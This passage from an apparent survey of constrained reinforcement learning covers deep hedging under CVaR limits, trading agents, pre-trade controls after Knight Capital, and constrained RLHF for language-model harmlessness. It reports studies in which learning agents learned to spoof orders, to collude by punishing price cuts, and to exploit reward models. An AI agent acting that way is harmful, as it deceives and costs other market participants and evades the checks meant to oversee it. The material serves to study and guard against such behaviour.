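Banks that sell options have a related problem. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the bank loses money if the share rises. To hedge, the bank holds some of the shares. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow. The bank charges $5 for a call with a fixed price of $100 and buys half a share. If the share rises, the bank owes $10, which the $5 charge and the $5 gain on the half share cover exactly. If it falls, the bank owes nothing, and the charge covers the $5 loss on the half share.

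Real prices can take many more values, and each adjustment to the hedge costs money. Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, train neural networks to decide how much to hold on each trading day. The final result is

p₀ − Z + [ δ₀(S₁ − S₀) + δ₁(S₂ − S₁) + … ] − trading costs

where p₀ is the price the bank charged, Z is what it owes at the end, Sₖ is the price of the share on day k, and δₖ is the number held. Training generates many price paths, calculates the result for each, and adjusts the networks to minimise a risk measure such as CVaR. Buehler and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, while Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, treat it as a separate method because it optimises the final result directly.

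Trading limits are hard constraints, such as a cap on vega, which measures how much an option's value changes when expected volatility changes. If the networks output a trade with a vega of 300 and the limit is 200, the software scales the whole trade down to two-thirds of its size. Another way to enforce a limit is to use a network whose output can't be negative, which prevents selling borrowed shares to bet on a price fall.

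The hedging networks minimize CVaR, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, rather than keep it below a limit. The bank uses the result to set its price. The main test used a 30-day call option with a strike price of 100 on a simulated share that started at 100, and the networks adjusted the hedge once a day. A standard model priced the option at 1.69. A bank had to charge 1.94 to break even on average over the worst half of outcomes, and 3.49 to do so over the worst 1%. The hedge optimized for the worst 1% had smaller extreme losses but a larger average error.

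This test included no trading costs or position limits. In other tests that added trading costs, the extra amount the bank had to charge grew roughly as the cost to the power of two-thirds, so costs eight times as high would add about four times as much to the price. Buehler and colleagues left a systematic treatment of trading limits to later research. All their results come from simulated markets.

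JPMorgan, where Buehler and his co-author Ben Wood worked, was using the method by 2019 to hedge some of its options on share indices. It had tried to automate hedging with classical models in 2008 but quickly gave up because staff had to keep correcting for trading costs, as Risk.net reports in *Deep hedging and the end of the Black-Scholes era*. Buehler told Risk.net in *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* that the main advantage of the learned strategies was speed, which let the bank quote higher volumes. The bank later extended the method to options with more complex payoffs on the Euro Stoxx index, according to *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets*.

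Fathi and Hientzsch, who work at Wells Fargo, wrote in 2023 that several other banks and financial institutions had started to use data-driven hedging. The main worry they heard from traders and analysts was model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong. Deep hedging is therefore in use, but its commercial benefits of greater speed and higher volumes don't show how the strategies perform in their worst 1% of outcomes.

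### A ceiling on tail losses

Recent work turns CVaR from an objective into a limit. An investor maximises expected wealth, for example, while keeping the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes below a set amount. CVaR is awkward to constrain directly because changing the strategy also changes which outcomes are the worst. The usual solution introduces a threshold η:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / a

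where L is the loss and a is the share of outcomes in the tail. In the earlier example, the five largest of 100 equally likely losses were 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110. With η = 20, they exceed the threshold by 0, 10, 20, 30 and 90, which adds up to 150 and averages 1.5 over all 100 outcomes. Dividing by 0.05 gives 30, and adding η gives 50, the correct CVaR. Since the formula contains only an ordinary average, a program can estimate it from samples and use a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

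*Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) applies this to an investor's loss at the end of a period. It shows that the multiplier approach reaches the same optimum as the original problem, under conditions that include a form of slack in the limit. That result relies on the problem being convex, which it generally isn't when a neural network chooses the trades. *A Martingale approach to continuous Portfolio Optimization under CVaR like constraints* (2025) uses multipliers for a related limit on how far the tail falls below the average result. These papers solve mathematical models of a market, so their methods count as proposed.

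*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the same kind of limit in RL by changing the reward at each step. Its example limits a velocity, so it provides no evidence about markets.

A limit on the final loss also does not restrict losses along the way. A fund that drops from 100 to 60 and recovers to 101 has no final loss, though many of its clients may have left at 60. Investors measure such falls by drawdown, the drop from the highest value so far, and controlling it requires a separate constraint.

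### Do these limits hold in a new crisis?

The main objection to CVaR limits is that a program can estimate the tail only from the data it has. Suppose a fund uses 1,000 past trading days and limits the average loss on the worst 1% of days to 5%. It lost an average of 4% on the ten worst of those days, so it meets the limit. In a later year, it loses 10% on each of five days. Those five days are 2% of that year's trading days, so the average loss on the worst 1% of days is 10%, twice the limit.

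In the option example, the hedge breaks even whether the share goes to $110 or $90, so a CVaR calculated from those two outcomes is zero, whatever fraction of the worst outcomes it averages. If the share instead jumps to $130 or falls to $70, the bank loses $10.

In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025), even slight shifts in the simulated prices made standard deep hedging perform much worse. A study covered in Risk.net's *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough* found that deep hedging did 30% worse than conventional hedging in its most realistic simulations. Risk.net's *The machines are coming for your pricing models* advises that banks must retrain their models after a structural change in the market, but the data for retraining arrive only once the change has begun.

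One response is to train on prices that are worse for the hedge than those in the data. He et al. train hedging networks on simulated price paths, after shifting each path in the direction that most increases the hedge's loss. They limit the overall size of the shifts and make them larger on paths where the loss is more sensitive to a shift. If one path is three times as sensitive as another and the root-mean-square shift is 50 cents, one version of the method shifts them by about 67 and 22 cents.

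If both prices in the option example move outward by $5, to $115 and $85, the bank loses $2.50. Half a share is still the best hedge, so the bank has to charge $7.50 instead of $5 to break even. At that higher charge, it loses business if competitors charge less, and it would still lose $7.50 if the stock jumped to $130.

He and colleagues found that hedges trained this way did better on new simulated data and kept working on real market data, including periods of market change. The test on real data was a backtest, in which they ran the strategy on past prices that couldn't change in response to its trades.

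A hedge also needs training data that resemble the present market. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) gives recent price paths more weight, which makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample size is 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the weights. If 100 past periods count equally, it is 100. If only the latest 20 count, it falls to 20, but the root-mean-square age of the data drops from 58 periods to 12.

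Schneider and colleagues then shift the paths and raise the probability of those on which the current hedge loses most. Raising probabilities alone would not help in the option example, because the hedge breaks even on both original paths. In simulated markets whose behaviour changed over time, combining the two methods gave the largest gains. The paper also proves a bound on the expected loss in the next period, assuming that the market never changes by more than a fixed amount from one period to the next. A sudden crisis may well break that assumption.

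Fixed position limits don't depend on a forecast. A bank that sells at most 1,000 of the options in the example loses at most $10,000 if the share moves by $30, whatever its model predicted. The limit doesn't cap the price move, so it has to be low enough for the bank to survive an extreme one.

A hard limit on position size can make a trading policy more difficult to train. At the investment firm Capital Fund Management, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) trained simulated traders with a maximum position of 2 units in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*. The software cut any larger position back to 2, so all actions beyond the limit had the same result and the policy learned little from them. Half of the 16 training runs failed. Adding a smooth penalty while keeping the hard limit prevented these failures when the reward contained no random noise. The penalty was almost zero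 at 2 units and rose steeply around 2.5, which helped the policy learn to stay within the limit.

A position limit can also increase risk if it applies to the hedge. If the bank in the option example could hold only 0.3 shares per option, it would lose $2 on an ordinary rise to $110. Similarly, a bank that suddenly needs to trade 1,000 units of vega but may trade only 200 a day will take five days to complete its hedge. Limiting how many options the bank sells avoids this problem.

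## What stops a trading agent from manipulating or disrupting a market?

Limits on positions and losses protect the trading firm much more than they protect everyone else in the market. A policy trained only to maximize profit may learn to mislead other traders, because doing so can be profitable.

### Learning to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. A spoofer who owns shares might place large orders to buy more, slightly below the highest bid. Other traders take this for real demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

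Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used RL to model why traders spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a trading program could learn to spoof by accident. He put a simple Q-learning agent into a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, ten of whom predicted prices from the order book. The agent could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market price, sell, cancel or refresh its orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

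The agent learned to spoof. Byrd had already trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions from simulations that included a hand-written spoofer. The network has to look at sequences because each action is acceptable by itself. It gives a score Θ between 0 and 1, which Byrd then used to guide the agent's training. One version of the method uses the score to shrink the reward for a profitable sale:

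new reward = reward × (1 − Θ)

A sale that earns $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100, so an honest sale that earns $300 is better. Before each choice, the other version scores the sequence that each possible action would complete. It then scales down the agent's estimate of that action's value in the same way, without changing the reward.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily loss of an order-book trader |
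|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Scaled-down actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |
| Unable to place waiting orders or cancel | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |

The last column leaves out the order-book trader with the fastest connection. The unguided spoofer kept less than 1% of what the order-book traders lost, and the rest went to other traders. A fine based on the spoofer's profit would therefore be far smaller than the damage.

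Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But he counts behaviour as spoofing only if the detector scores it highly, and the order-book traders still lost almost 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that couldn't cancel orders. Some of the remaining profit may come from misleading orders that the detector misses. Byrd accepts that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together.

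The reduced reward is also a penalty, not a constraint. A spoof that earns $5,000 with a score of 0.9 still counts as $500, more than the $300 from honest trading, and nothing limits how often the agent may spoof.

Byrd suggests that a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident might not be breaking the American law against spoofing. That law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel orders, and under the regulator's guidance, merely reckless trading doesn't qualify.

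### Learning to keep prices high

A single dishonest trader can spoof a market, but collusion needs at least two, and people usually have to talk to each other to arrange it. In 2018 the economist Ulrich Schwalbe judged that collusion between algorithms was far harder to achieve than legal scholars assumed, and *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) still presented broadly the same view.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs could do it in simulation. Two firms sold competing products, and in each round a Q-learning program for each firm chose one of 15 prices. Each program knew only the previous round's prices and its own profits. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

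gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms act as a single monopolist. After training, the gain was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings. In the main version it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other program then lowered its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. For example, when both had settled at 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. That was still above the competitive price of about 1.47, so the punishment was milder than it could have been. The program forced to cut its price gained in the first round but usually ended up 3 to 4% worse off overall. Price cuts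 were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

So the programs had learned to punish. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level.

### Traders who hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. Neither can make more by changing only its own order. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But then either could buy 4,500 instead and make $20,250, leaving the other with $13,500.

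Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market of this kind. Two Q-learning traders knew each asset's true value, other investors traded for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker set the price. The Q-learning traders restrained their trading in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, the price was a fairly clear sign of how much the learning traders had bought. Both traders learned to punish price moves much larger than restrained trading would explain by trading aggressively, mostly in the next period, and then returning to smaller orders. They achieved about 75% of the possible gain from collusion, which made their profits about 10% higher than under competition. When the researchers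 removed the previous price from the traders' inputs, the gain fell to zero.

With a lot of random trading, punishment didn't work because the traders couldn't tell a rival's large order from noise. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order, the other didn't react. The learning traders still kept their orders small, because a flaw in how they learned made them all cautious. A large order loses heavily if other investors happen to buy at the same time. After such a loss, the program rates large orders as bad and seldom tries them again, so its low estimate goes uncorrected. After a lucky large order, the program keeps placing large orders until the average result corrects its estimate.

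Both kinds of restraint made prices less informative and the market less liquid. The restraint harms investors on the other side of the trades whether the programs are clever or badly trained.

### Could this happen outside a simulation?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. Calvano and colleagues instead test whether the firms reward cooperation and punish cheating. Learned punishment passes that test, but shared caution may not, as Dou and colleagues concede. Brown's point matters legally because competition law mostly targets agreements, but the extra profit costs other investors just as much without one.

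A more serious objection is that the result may depend on the algorithm. Both teams used Q-learning with a table of values, a much simpler method than the PPO that trains RBC's Aiden. Programs that learn together may also coordinate unusually easily. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained with, the gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

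Dou and colleagues report that collusion persisted across many settings, including when traders learned at different speeds. In an earlier draft, they wrote that identical algorithms help collusion but aren't necessary for it. They also argued that firms would be unlikely to adopt better algorithms, since rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is hard to believe of hedge funds, because a fund that could beat its rivals for a year would probably take the profit, just as members of ordinary cartels often cheat.

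Training time is the other weak point. Calvano's programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, and Dou's took between 20 million and 50 billion. At one trade a second, around the clock, Dou's programs would take from about eight months to nearly 1,600 years. At 1,000 trades a second, they would take from under six hours to about 19 months, but a real market would change a great deal in 19 months.

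Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in simulation first. Simulation training helps less with collusion than with most skills because much of what a program learns is how to deal with a particular rival, as the experiment with strangers shows. Calvano and colleagues also warn that their results can't be applied directly to financial markets. These experiments make learned collusion plausible enough to test for, but they don't show that any real trading system has learned to collude.

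According to Dou and colleagues' earlier draft, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had warned of this possibility, and its then chair, Gary Gensler, had said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers knowing. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

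### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The standard example of runaway trading comes from Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It involved no machine learning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012, when the firm started using new software to route customers' orders.

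A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the function. When 212 small customer orders reached this server, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled them.

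In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million on them.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would not have helped. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

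Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC adopted that rule, 15c3-5, in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market, and it requires their chief executives to certify the controls every year. The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has imposed similar requirements since 2018.

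| Check | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reject orders outside set price limits | Block orders outside a set price range |
| Size | Reject orders above a set size | Cap the value and volume of each order |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Cap the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| Total exposure | Credit and capital limits for customers and the firm | Market and credit risk limits based partly on the firm's capital |
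| Emergency stop | Not listed separately | A kill switch that can cancel all unfilled orders at once |

These checks are a safety filter for orders. They work on any trading program, learned or not, and don't depend on how well its designers chose the reward. They are also simpler than a self-driving car's safety filter, because most of them compare an order with a fixed number instead of predicting what will happen next.

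The limit on total exposure matters most in a case like Knight's, where the system made millions of trades. Suppose a faulty program repeatedly buys 100 shares at $30. Each $3,000 order passes the checks on price and size, but with an automatic limit of $2 million, the software would block the 667th order.

A kill switch is a weaker fallback for a trading agent than an emergency stop is for a car. It cancels unfilled orders, but the firm still holds the positions from trades already made. Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its orders stopped. Stopping a hedging policy can even add risk, because the options it was hedging keep changing in value.

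### When every order is lawful

A spoofer's orders can be normal in size and price, so they can pass all these checks. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation. Like Byrd's detector, this monitoring finds only patterns that someone has trained it to detect or written into its rules.

Collusion is even harder to catch. In the example above, the colluding traders each buy 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, so they are further below every limit on size and exposure. A stricter limit would not help, and a firm that checks only its own orders can't see that a rival is holding back too.

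Other harmful strategies also consist of ordinary orders. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) used PPO to train a simulated market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell. It traded alongside a program that was filling a large order in equal pieces at regular intervals, and it learned to profit from the large order's effect on the price. This didn't necessarily make the large order much more expensive to fill. The researchers also gave the market maker information that a real one would have to work out, namely when the order was present and whether it was a buy or a sell.

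Calvano and colleagues suggest a test for collusion that would not work on people. An authority could demand copies of the algorithms, run them in a simulated market, force one to compete harder for a round, and see whether the others retaliate. If they do, removing recent prices from their inputs might stop it, as it did for Dou's traders, though most trading strategies need those prices for legitimate reasons.

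This test would miss shared caution, which involves no retaliation. The authority would have to compare the programs' trades with what competitive traders would have done with the same information. Researchers can calculate the competitive result in a simulation because they set the asset's true value, but nobody in a real market knows that value at the time of the trade.

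## How is harmlessness made a constraint in training a language model?

To limit harmful answers from a language model, researchers train another model to predict how harmful people would find each answer, then set a limit on the predicted harm. They rely on predictions because no instrument measures how harmful a piece of advice is, whereas sensors and accounts can measure a scrape, a torque or a trading loss.

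### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next.

People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

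P = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

where r is the reward model's score. If the scores differ by 1.5, the formula predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 82% of comparisons.

The language model then becomes the policy. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, an action is the next token, and the reward model scores the finished answer. Training on that score alone tends to make the answers worse, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, explain. The reward model is only an approximation, and training can find odd text that it happens to score well. RLHF therefore deducts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximises the average of

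r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the current model and the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. The drift penalty keeps the model close to where it began, but the starting model may itself give harmful answers.

### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which answer is better overall, which is hard when the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more helpful answer is full and well organised, while the safer one refuses and warns about the law.

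Dai and colleagues at Peking University had annotators judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. The annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness labels and 66.5% of the safety labels, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

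The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, r. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, c, which minimises

−log σ( c(y₁) − c(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ × c(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ × c(y₂) )

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term alone would determine only the differences between costs, so adding 100 to every cost would leave it unchanged and a limit on cost would be meaningless. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

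Dai and colleagues would have liked to require c ≤ 0 for every possible answer, but found that too hard to guarantee with RL. They settled for the CMDP's usual limit, d, on the average cost. It was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. PPO trains the model on reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier changes with a running average of the cost:

new λ = λ × exp( α × λ × (average cost − d) )

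With α at 0.04 and λ at 1, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ by about 8%. Because the update multiplies λ instead of adding to it, λ can never become negative.

### Two answers and a multiplier

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A is detailed and risky, with r = 3 and c = 2. Answer B is more guarded, with r = 1.5 and c = −1. Without the drift penalty, A scores 3 − 2λ and B scores 1.5 + λ. The scores are equal at λ = 0.5. A scores higher below that value, and B scores higher above it.

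If this were the only prompt and the limit were 0, the best policy would still give answer A a third of the time. Its average cost would be (1/3 × 2) − (2/3 × 1) = 0, exactly on the limit, and its average reward would be 2. Like the delivery robot that takes the fast route on one trip in five, the model would incur as much cost as the limit allows. It would meet the constraint even though a third of its answers to this prompt were harmful. A limit of −1 would rule A out, which is one reason to set the limit below zero, as Dai and colleagues did in the later rounds.

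### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In each round they generated answers with the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO with the multiplier. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, which they added to the training data.

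Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after the third round. Human judges also rated the later model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The fall to 2.45% is impressive, and it is based on human labels instead of the cost model's own scores. But the evaluation set included prompts written for the same 14 categories and a tenth of the attack prompts from each attack phase, so it resembled the training data. It also covered only single questions, although a user can approach a dangerous subject gradually over several turns. Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

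The comparison models used seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Low weights resulted in too little emphasis on safety, and high weights in too little on helpfulness. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adaptive multiplier when GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, was the judge.

### Credit for being extra safe

A limit on average cost always lets good cases offset bad ones, but Safe RLHF makes this problem worse because its costs can be negative. The delivery robot can't have fewer than zero scrapes on a trip, which limits how much a safe trip can offset. In Safe RLHF, very safe answers to easy prompts can have costs well below zero, so they can offset more of the harm in other answers.

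A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. This conflicts with one of the original reasons for using limits, which was that safety has a saturation point. A harmless answer, such as a bread recipe, can't make up for instructions on poisoning someone.

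The problem also appears in trained models. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied. They also scored the released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B. Its average cost was −12.5, but 9.4% of its answers had costs above zero.

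Their fix, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts only violations. It replaces c with max(c, 0), so the two answers in their example have costs of 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. In practice, RePO splits each training batch into safe answers, which train the model only to be more helpful, and unsafe answers, which train it on a mix of reward and cost. The weight on cost rises with the average violation, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls, so strictly speaking it is a growing penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier.

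In the example with answers A and B, B's negative cost no longer raises its score, so B scores higher than A only when the weight exceeds 0.75 instead of 0.5. But no mixture of the two answers satisfies the constraint, so the weight keeps rising as long as the model ever gives answer A.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety preferences one after the other. The table gives the share of answers judged safe and the change in average reward from the starting model.

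| Model and method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untreated | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untreated | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

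RePO was the safest method on both models by both measures, without sacrificing helpfulness. But the first column overstates its safety, because the cost model that graded the answers was also used in RePO's training. GPT-4 rated 28% of the answers from Alpaca-7B trained with RePO as unsafe, compared with 4% for the cost model. The two evaluations used largely different test prompts, which could explain some of this gap.

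### Asking for a margin of confidence

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample of answers, and a sample can come in under the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets part of the prompts aside before training. It trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The finished model then answers the prompts set aside, and passes only if

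average cost + t × s / √m ≤ d

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of prompts, and t depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 8 and the developer wants 90% confidence, for which t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is 0.16 and the upper bound is −0.04, so the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the margin rises to 0.32 and the upper bound to 0.12, so the same model fails.

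Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, allowing a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. None of the 30 models broke the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

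In a second experiment, with Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers tightened the limit from 0 to −12 in five steps, running each setting only once. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 then compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, preferring HC-RLHF's in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

The test makes the claim about the average more reliable, but very safe answers can still offset harmful ones in that average. The test also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, but Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

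### Skipping the reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF requires training three models: the reward model, the cost model and the language model. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) reduce this to two by using DPO, the preference method from the driving section, which needs no separate RL stage.

DPO rests on a property of the drift penalty. The best policy for a given reward makes high-reward answers more likely in a predictable way, so its probabilities reveal the reward:

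r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β × [ log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)) ]

The first model trains on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO, and its probabilities then stand in for a reward model. The second trains on harm comparisons. Its target is a policy for the combined score, r − λc, and rearranging that score gives the difference in cost between two answers:

cost difference = (reward difference − combined-score difference) / λ

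The reward difference between two answers comes from the first model, and the combined difference comes from the second model's probabilities. Training adjusts the second model until the cost differences implied by these two values match the annotators' judgements of which answer is more harmful. If answer A's reward is 1.5 higher than answer B's and its cost is 3 higher, the combined difference at λ = 1 should be 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. With β = 1, the second model's odds of producing A rather than B should then be about 0.22 times the starting model's odds.

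The method repeats the second step while adjusting the multiplier λ, so developers don't need to know the right value beforehand. It saves the most work when they already have a model trained for helpfulness. Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the result can fall short of the best reward and how far it can exceed the cost limit. In their experiments, the method beat SACPO and roughly matched a variant called P-SACPO, which lacks such proven bounds. Its main advantage is that it uses less memory. The constraint is still on the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

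### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would do without the adaptive multiplier. As with the delivery robot, it guarantees the limit only on average over the rounds of training, and they object that a developer can't average the parameters of a large network across rounds. They fix λ in advance and maximise

E[r] − λ × max( E[c] − d, 0 )

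This penalty applies only to cost above the limit, whereas the simple penalty that failed for the delivery robot applied to every unit of cost. With answers A and B and a limit of 0, the best policy is to choose A a third of the time for any λ above 0.5. Under the simple penalty, a λ of 5 would rule out A completely. Setting the penalty too high is therefore much less damaging here, at least in theory.

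Under the paper's theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate λ by trying several values. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find. So the guarantee doesn't apply to the trained model, and the method still needs some of the tuning it was supposed to remove.

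The experiments don't settle the argument. The seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried penalized the whole cost, so their poor results aren't evidence against penalizing only the excess. Pandit and colleagues had human judges compare their system's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. The judges found the new system's answers less harmful on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, but that system also had a new cost model, which may explain the improvement.

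An adaptive multiplier still seems the better default when nobody knows how heavily to penalize harm to keep the model within the limit. If a fixed λ is too low, the model can exceed the limit, whichever kind of penalty the developer uses, and nothing in training corrects this. If swings in the adaptive multiplier make training unstable, a penalty on harm above the limit is a reasonable alternative, provided that the developer sets λ high and tests the trained model.

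Although the paper uses the word "certifiable", it acknowledges that the method limits harm only "in expectation (not per-sample)". The cost model scores each answer between 0 and 1, so a safe answer can't offset an unlimited amount of harm in others. However, with a limit of 0.1 on the average score, nine perfectly safe answers and one certainly harmful answer would still meet the limit.

### Applying the trade-off at run time

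All these methods change the language model's parameters, so a developer who wants a stricter limit has to retrain it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the parameters unchanged and apply the multiplier λ when the model answers. For each prompt, the model writes several complete answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

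They find λ in advance from a small set of prompts. The drift penalty makes this easy, because for any λ the best policy has a known form:

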